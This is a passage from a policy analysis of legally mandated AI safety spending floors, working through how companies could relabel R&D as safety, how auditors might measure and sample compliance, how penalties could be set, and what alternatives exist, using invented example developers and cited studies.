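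It is less clear that publicity would push in the right direction. An injury count measures harm, so everyone agrees that a lower number is better. Even investors who care only about money dislike accidents that close a mine. But investors would disagree about whether a higher safety share is better, because it measures spending. Some would see Company X's 7 percent as neglect, while others would see 15 percent as money that a faster rival is spending on better models. A disclosure rule aimed mainly at investors could therefore reward the company with the lowest share. Customers, employees and legislators are more likely to want a high share, so the figures would have to reach them too.

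Companies could also raise their published safety share by relabelling other spending as safety, but injuries are much harder to relabel. The mining evidence therefore supports publishing incidents and test results more strongly than publishing budgets.

South Korea's rules on information security are closer in form to what an AI law might require. From 2011 its financial regulators said that in banks and other financial companies, IT workers should make up 5 percent of staff, security workers 5 percent of IT staff, and security 7 percent of the IT budget. These ratios lapsed in 2020. Since 2022 many larger companies have had to publish their information security spending and staff numbers. The disclosure rule shows that a government can require companies to report safety spending and staff separately. It is much weaker evidence that such reports change behaviour, because Korean companies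 also suffered several major data breaches in these years, which would have given them good reason to spend more anyway.

### A few developers with fast-growing budgets

India calculated its 2 percent from average profits over three years, which steadies a company's obligation when profits fluctuate. The same method would badly weaken a floor for AI. If Company X's R&D budget had doubled each year, from $2.25 billion two years ago to $9 billion now, the three-year average would be $5.25 billion. A floor of one-third of that average would be $1.75 billion, only 19 percent of the current budget. A floor for AI could avoid most of this lag by using the current year's actual budget and settling any shortfall afterwards, as American insurers did with their refunds for 2011. The insurance rule has since moved to three years of data as well. A single-year calculation would suit a developer whose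 budget can change greatly within a year, provided that someone decides where the money for a shortfall should go.

A rule that lets companies explain themselves instead of paying might also work less well for AI. Of 53 large Indian companies whose reports Dharmapala and Khanna could use, only about a third spent the full 2 percent in the first year. Nearly all the others gave an explanation, often a weak one, such as that the rule was new or that good causes were hard to find. Spending still rose, perhaps because most large companies could easily afford 2 percent of profit. Company X, by contrast, would have to find $2.37 billion a year to reach one-third. It could explain every year that there were not enough qualified safety researchers, which would be true for some time.

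The size of the spending demanded is a more general reason for caution. When news of India's rule broke in August 2010, investors expected the 2 percent to be compulsory, and the market value of companies just above the profit threshold fell by roughly 3 percent compared with those just below it. That estimate is only marginally significant, but *Who Benefits from Mandatory CSR?* also finds that the rule reduced companies' value. Dharmapala and Khanna attribute perhaps a third of the loss to the cost of committees, consultants and paperwork rather than to the required spending. Yet there was little sign that companies held down their profits to stay below the threshold. A floor that took a quarter of a developer's R&D budget would give it far stronger reasons to avoid the rule, for example by moving research to a country without one.

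Having few developers makes them easier to audit but makes the rule harder to evaluate. The Chinese and American studies could isolate a rule's effect because they covered hundreds or thousands of companies, some of them unaffected by the rule. A floor for frontier AI would cover nearly every company worth comparing. If safety shares rose from 6 to 15 percent over two years in which models also became more dangerous, nobody could say with confidence how much of the increase was due to the law. Even the ten Indian companies that cut back outnumber the AI developers likely to be above any given floor.

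## How compliance with an AI safety spending floor could be measured

Because AI developers could relabel so much of their ordinary research as safety work, a regulator enforcing a floor of one-third would spend most of its effort deciding what counts. The job has seven steps:

1. Fix the unit: money, staff hours or computing power.
2. Define AI R&D, which gives the total.
3. Classify each project as safety, capabilities or both.
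4. Split the cost of projects that serve both.
5. Audit a sample of projects.
6. Estimate how much of the safety spending is new.
7. Apply a penalty to any shortfall.

### Reaching one-third without a new dollar

Company Y, a second invented developer, spends $10 billion a year on AI R&D, including $0.77 billion on research purely about safety. The same budget pays for evaluations (tests of what the models can do and how they behave), security against theft of the models, and monitoring for misuse by customers. It also includes $3 billion for post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a vast body of text, when the developer teaches it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and complete tasks.

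| What Company Y counts | Amount added | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety research | $0.77 billion | 7.7% |
| plus evaluations | $0.2 billion | 9.7% |
| plus security | $0.5 billion | 14.7% |
| plus misuse monitoring | $0.4 billion | 18.7% |
| plus half of post-training | $1.5 billion | 33.7% |

Company Y now passes a one-third floor, although it has hired nobody and bought no chips. If only dedicated research counted, it would have to move another $2.56 billion into safety.

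Of these additions, checking whether a model can help build a weapon and catching customers who try to build one are safety work by almost any definition. Security is more debatable, because a company would protect its most valuable property from thieves anyway. The last addition is the main problem, because the choice to count half of post-training is arbitrary. Company Y would break the law if it counted 48 percent of post-training, which would make its safety share 33.1 percent, but would comply if it counted 49 percent, which would raise the share to 33.4 percent.

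### The unit and the total

Measuring compliance in dollars includes salaries, chips and outside contracts, but the result depends on how a company prices the chips it owns. Suppose Company Y's safety teams use 100 million chip-hours a year, which cost the company $2 each but would rent for $4. It could report $200 million or $400 million for the same work. A rule can limit this fairly easily by requiring companies to use the same chip price for safety and capabilities work.

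In 2024 the EU's drafters proposed targets measured in staff hours, but later dropped them. Since then, AI agents have taken over much of the work. By August 2026 Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D, according to IT之家. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project that Anthropic gave to nine agents. They worked for a combined 800 hours, used about $18,000 of computing power and closed 97 percent of the performance gap on the task. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week.

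A rule that counted only human hours would record about 80 hours for the two researchers and almost none for the agents, even though the agents achieved far more. Under such a rule, a developer that handed its safety research to agents would appear to be abandoning it.

Counting an agent's hour like a person's would be worse. The agents in that project cost about $22.50 an hour. Company X has 2,000 research staff, 300 of them in safety. If they each work 1,800 hours a year and the company has no agents yet, it could bring safety work to one-third of all hours by adding 990,000 hours of agents' safety work, for about $22 million. Bringing safety to one-third of spending would take $2.37 billion. In practice Company X would also use agents for capabilities work, which would raise the total hours. But agents would then account for most hours in both safety and capabilities, and counting hours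 would be little more than a crude way to measure computing power.

Computing power is easier to check, but it leaves out people, and a developer could use up its quota on large experiments that nobody needs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

where labour can be human or AI. If safety research worked the same way, giving a safety team five times as many chips and no extra labour would only about double its progress. So money is the better unit for a floor that should capture the whole effort, and computing power is better for one that has to work soon. Staff numbers are worth reporting but should not decide whether a company complies.

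The total also needs a definition. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) defines development as preparing data, training models, building software around them and testing them. It leaves out human labour, operations and buying hardware, so it would not suit a floor set in money. Its definition of a developer is more useful, because companies in a formal partnership can count as one. A developer could then not reduce its total by moving training runs to a partner. A regulator could also compare the reported total with outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) how it estimates the computing power that five large developers use for R&D and for running their models.

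### Why safety and capabilities are hard to separate

Much post-training relies on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe, but it also makes the model a better product.

Interpretability and robustness research have the same double use. Interpretability research, the study of a model's inner workings, might reveal that a model is deceiving its users. It might also reveal why the model keeps failing at arithmetic, which would help the company build a stronger one. Robustness research makes models behave reliably when they meet unusual or hostile inputs. This can prevent criminals from bypassing a model's safeguards, as well as keep a coding agent from failing partway through a task.

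Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested in *Safetywashing* whether common measures of safety are distinct from measures of ability. They combined the results of 12 ability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capabilities score for each of 26 chat models. The score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, with 100 percent meaning that they were identical.

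Two of the benchmarks were popular measures of "alignment" with human preferences. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that an AI model grades, had a 78.7 percent correlation with the capabilities score. Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, had a 62.1 percent correlation. The capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so by this standard MT-Bench was as much a test of capabilities as they were. Scores on both alignment benchmarks also closely followed the computing power used to train the models.

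Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when someone presents progress in capabilities as progress in safety. When scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with capabilities, a higher score is poor evidence of safety work in particular, because training a bigger model would probably have raised it too. The work behind the score may still have helped safety, since a model that understands instructions better may cause fewer accidents. Ren and colleagues studied benchmarks rather than budgets, and the models they tested are long out of date.

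Given this result, a regulator could refuse to count a project whose only evidence of success is a benchmark whose scores track general capabilities. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capabilities, which would make this rule easier to apply. The rule would exclude post-training that only makes users happier with the answers. A company could still choose a benchmark that measures nothing useful, because a low correlation with capabilities does not make a benchmark a good measure of safety.

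More recent proposals allow for substantial overlap between safety and capabilities research. The AI Futures Project, for example, expects most research to combine the two. When it modelled its own 25 percent floor, it assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as giving capabilities work another 5 percent of all computing power would.

Westover and Sheffield set three tests for a definition of capabilities work. Restricting that work should substantially slow AI progress, the slowdown should hold even if companies reframe their projects to avoid the label, and reasonable experts should largely agree on how to classify a given activity. A definition that let Company Y count half of its post-training as safety would fail at least the last test, because no expert could explain why the share should be half.

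### Splitting joint costs

Post-training is a joint cost, meaning that it serves safety and capabilities at once and any split between them is a convention. The choice of convention matters more to Company Y than anything it does in its laboratories:

| Rule for the $3 billion of post-training | Amount counted as safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Count none of it | $0 | 18.7% |
| Count only the extra cost of safety | $0.3 billion | 21.7% |
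| Count half | $1.5 billion | 33.7% |
| Count all of it | $3 billion | 48.7% |

The extra cost is what Company Y would save by leaving the safety part out. In the table, post-training without the training in refusals and the related checks would cost $2.7 billion. Counting the extra cost is the best rule in principle, because it comes closest to what the company gives up for safety. But it requires estimating what a programme the company never ran would have cost, and only the company has the data. An auditor could partly check the estimate by looking up which training runs used safety data and how many chip-hours they took.

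Counting none of it is much simpler, and Anthropic did this with mixed research when it calculated its 6 percent figure. But this penalises a company for building safety into its main training, which may protect more people than a separate research project that never reaches a product. A legislature can compensate by setting a lower floor. Company Y would have to fund $230 million of new safety work under a 10 percent floor that counted only dedicated research, but none under a one-third floor that let it count half of post-training. Companies would also continue most of their post-training without credit, because customers want models that follow instructions.

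### Auditing a sample

Dean and Larsen describe how a company could produce figures that an auditor can test. The company would log every R&D job that runs on its chips, with the job's owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. It would convert hours on different chips into one common unit, then classify the jobs using AI and human judgement. Perhaps every two weeks, it would publish the totals, an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capabilities work. A project that used twice as much computing power would be twice as likely to be chosen.

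A sample of 30 projects is enough to expose crude relabelling. If 10 percent of the computing power that a company claims for safety really goes to capabilities work, the sample has a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one capabilities project. But it is too small to measure the rate of relabelling precisely. If an auditor rejected 6 of the 30 projects, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 8 and 39 percent.

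False claims are even harder to catch when a company barely meets the one-third floor. Company Y clears it by only $37 million, so it would fall short if 1.1 percent of its claim were false. If an auditor sampled 30 projects in proportion to dollars instead of chip-hours, the chance of including a falsely claimed one would be only 28 percent. With 26 reports a year, the auditor would sample 780 projects and almost certainly include a falsely claimed one, but would still have to recognise it.

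Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies try hard to cheat. If this means 6 percent of all computing power, the error would exceed the 4 percent that their sample company uses for R&D outside capabilities. That may be precise enough for a cap on capabilities work, which is their main aim, but not for a floor on something as small as safety research.

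Auditors must also check that the logs include all computing power, which Lifland treats as a separate part of the audit. Technical proof can help with this. According to a UN brief (2025), outsiders can verify, now or in the near future, the amount of computing power and how it is divided between training models and running them. But safety and capabilities researchers both train and run models, so neither measurement shows the purpose of the work. Gan also thinks it is harder to tell the two kinds of research apart than to measure computing power. Hardware checks could therefore help verify a developer's total computing power much better than the share used for safety.

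### How much of the spending is new

Additionality is the part of reported spending that would not have happened without the rule. A regulator can estimate it by making a company recalculate an earlier year under the new definitions. If S₀ and R₀ are safety resources and total AI R&D in the earlier year, and S₁ and R₁ are the current figures, then

additional spending = S₁ − (S₀ / R₀) × R₁

Suppose Company Y spent $6 billion on AI R&D in the year before the floor, including $2.02 billion in the categories it now counts as safety. It now spends $10 billion on AI R&D and counts $3.37 billion of that as safety, an apparent increase of $1.35 billion. But safety's share was about 33.7 percent in both years, so none of the increase is additional. If the earlier share had been 28 percent, about $570 million would be additional.

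The formula assumes that the share would have stayed the same without the law, but a serious AI accident might have raised it anyway. A company that expected the law could also hold back safety spending for a year to make its later increase look larger, so the earlier year should predate the bill.

Additionality, meaning spending that would not have happened without the law, would be a bad condition for compliance even if it could be estimated perfectly. It would give credit to a developer that rose from 2 to 10 percent because of the law, but not to one that had reached 35 percent by itself. Additionality is more useful for judging whether the law works than for judging a particular company.

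### Penalties

Existing penalties are far too small to enforce a spending floor. If Company Y promised in its California framework to spend one-third on safety, and an auditor rejected the post-training spending it claimed as safety, it would be $1.46 billion short. The fine would be at most $1 million per violation, according to METR's summary of frontier AI laws, so paying it would be much cheaper than keeping the promise.

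A payment equal to the shortfall would work better, and the money could go to independent safety research. It would also avoid a sudden jump in the penalty at the threshold. If the law instead imposed a flat fine of $500 million on any company below one-third, Company Y would avoid the whole fine by counting 49 percent of post-training as safety spending instead of 48, a $30 million change in its books. With a payment equal to the shortfall, the same change would save it only $23 million. China's tax cut had this kind of jump, which gave companies close to the threshold a strong reason to relabel spending.

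Falsifying records should carry a larger penalty than the spending shortfall it hides. If auditors catch one false claim in four and the company then pays only what it owed, it can expect to lose 25 cents for every dollar it hides. The payment would have to exceed four times the shortfall for cheating to lose money on average. A company that openly classified a project as safety should owe only the shortfall if auditors reject the classification, or it would have a reason to hide doubtful cases.

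### Ways to make relabelling harder

The simplest remedy is a closed list of the work that counts as safety spending. If the list included safety research, evaluations and misuse monitoring but not security or post-training, Company Y's safety share would be 13.7 percent. A list would steer money towards the methods its drafters knew about, much as Microsoft feared the EU's working-hour targets would. The regulator could reduce this effect by revising the list every year and letting companies meet up to a tenth of the requirement with unlisted safety work.

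Prior approval would let a company find out whether a project counts before starting it, but AI agents can finish some projects in days, before an official has read the application. Reviewers would also have to predict what the research will do. Ren and colleagues found it difficult to tell in advance which safety benchmarks would be independent of capabilities, and plausible arguments were a poor guide. Approval therefore makes sense only for the largest projects, and only if the regulator checks the results afterwards. Small projects matter less, since Westover and Sheffield treat work that uses little computing power as negligible.

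If compliance were averaged over several years, a company would not break the law just because one huge training run had temporarily lowered its safety share. But the company could also postpone safety work. In Gan's model, safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage, so the same research is less useful if it comes late. A company could miss the floor this year, exceed it two years later and still meet it on average, after training its most dangerous models without the research. Averaging over four quarters would smooth out the effect of most large training runs without allowing such a long delay.

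Reporting by category without a total avoids the worst incentive. Company Y would publish $0.77 billion for safety research, $0.2 billion for evaluations, $0.5 billion for security, $0.4 billion for monitoring and $3 billion for post-training, which it would label as mixed. Readers could decide which figures to add up. Journalists would probably calculate a total anyway, but they could do it the same way for every company. This works well for a disclosure rule but can't enforce a floor, which requires a total.

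The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors check whether work is public instead of whether it is safety research. Only computing power used for published research or donated to outside safety groups would count towards the floor. A company that used its quota for capabilities research would pay the full cost, and its rivals would get the results for free. That should discourage companies from relabelling capabilities research as safety research, without anyone having to judge each project's purpose.

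Safety researchers often need to experiment on the company's newest models and code. If they had to publish everything, the company might give them older systems, which would make the research less useful. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions, for example for code that reveals a model's design, and let auditors approve other redactions case by case. Auditors would see the full records and make sure the company disclosed any progress in capabilities. This seems more workable than classifying every project, although it works better for computing power than for salaries.

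Some useful safety work should never become public, such as a detailed method for making a model help with a biological weapon. The AI Futures Project's other option suits such cases better. Auditors would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any insights from it in its best models. The regulator would then adjust the spending floor to account for that gain.

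Embedded evaluators could do much of this checking. To assess Anthropic, METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In that time, evaluators could check five of the two-week reports that Dean and Larsen propose. METR accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and a company could withdraw both. A law could protect evaluators by guaranteeing their access and letting the regulator appoint them.

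Employees know things that logs do not record, such as whether a "robustness" project began as an attempt to improve a coding product. The AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how a company uses its computing power if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. Many employees own shares in their company and would lose money by exposing it, so auditors cannot rely only on volunteers. They could also interview randomly chosen staff and ask what result would have made their project a success. Coaching 50 engineers is much harder than renaming a budget line, though honest engineers will still disagree about how to classify work that serves both safety and products.

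### Other rules a legislature could choose

A legislature could require particular tasks instead of an amount of spending. Company Y might have to protect its models from theft, monitor customers for misuse, and test each new model for the ability to help build weapons. It already spends $1.1 billion on such work. An inspector could read the test records or repeat a test, without having to decide whether the engineers' salaries count as safety spending.

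Required tasks have two weaknesses. A company can do them badly, which the regulator can counter by setting minimum standards and repeating some tests without warning. The second is harder to fix, because nobody can order a company to discover how to control models smarter than people. A spending floor can at least fund attempts. But Company Y's floor would fund such research only if the definition of safety spending excluded post-training and other work the company does anyway.

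An adequacy duty avoids the need to count safety spending but leaves the standard vague. ARI (2026) would address this by holding every developer's safety framework to minimum federal standards that define what is adequate, with independent assurance to verify compliance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers a model for that assurance, with audits that cover four categories of risk and draw on industries where outside checks are more mature. Assessors could still disagree about the same company, which is a real drawback, but classifying Company Y's post-training takes just as much judgement and gives a regulator less information about danger. Safety spending would remain useful as evidence, for example that a company had tested a model too hastily.

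A levy for independent research is the easiest of these rules to enforce. At 1 percent of AI R&D spending, Company Y would pay $100 million a year into a public fund. The regulator would only have to check the company's $10 billion R&D total and confirm that the money had arrived. Relabelling post-training as safety would not reduce the payment, because the levy is based on total AI R&D spending.

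Outside researchers could use the money. Many cannot afford to work with the most advanced models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*, which describes the non-profit's cluster of 80 specialised chips that researchers can use for free. If each chip costs $2 an hour, running such a cluster all year costs about $1.4 million, and Company Y's levy would pay for about 70 such clusters.

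Funding alone would not give outside researchers access to unreleased models, so a levy would need to come with a right of access for approved researchers. Some of the research might also advance capabilities, as it would inside a company, but at least every developer could use the published results. A levy could not replace a large floor. Covering Company Y's $2.56 billion shortfall under the strictest count would take a levy of almost 26 percent, and outside groups probably could not spend that much well for years.

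| Design | What someone has to check | Could evaluators check it with today's access? |
|---|---|---|
| Floor in money, including joint costs | purpose of every project, and a split of mixed work | no |
| Floor in computing power, published work only | logs, publication and hidden chips | partly; logs and publication are easier than hidden chips |
| Report by category, without a total | logs and accounts | yes, if their remit includes them |
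| Required tasks | test records and repeated tests | yes |
| Adequacy duty | whether safeguards match the danger | partly, with a lot of judgement |
| Levy on AI R&D | the total and the payment | yes, though financial auditors could do it |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have announced this kind of access, and only Anthropic is known to have included the division of computing power in the scope of its evaluators' work. A regulator could already collect a levy from other developers and require them to do tasks whose results it can test on released models. To enforce a spending floor or verify a report by category, it would first have to secure access for auditors inside those companies.
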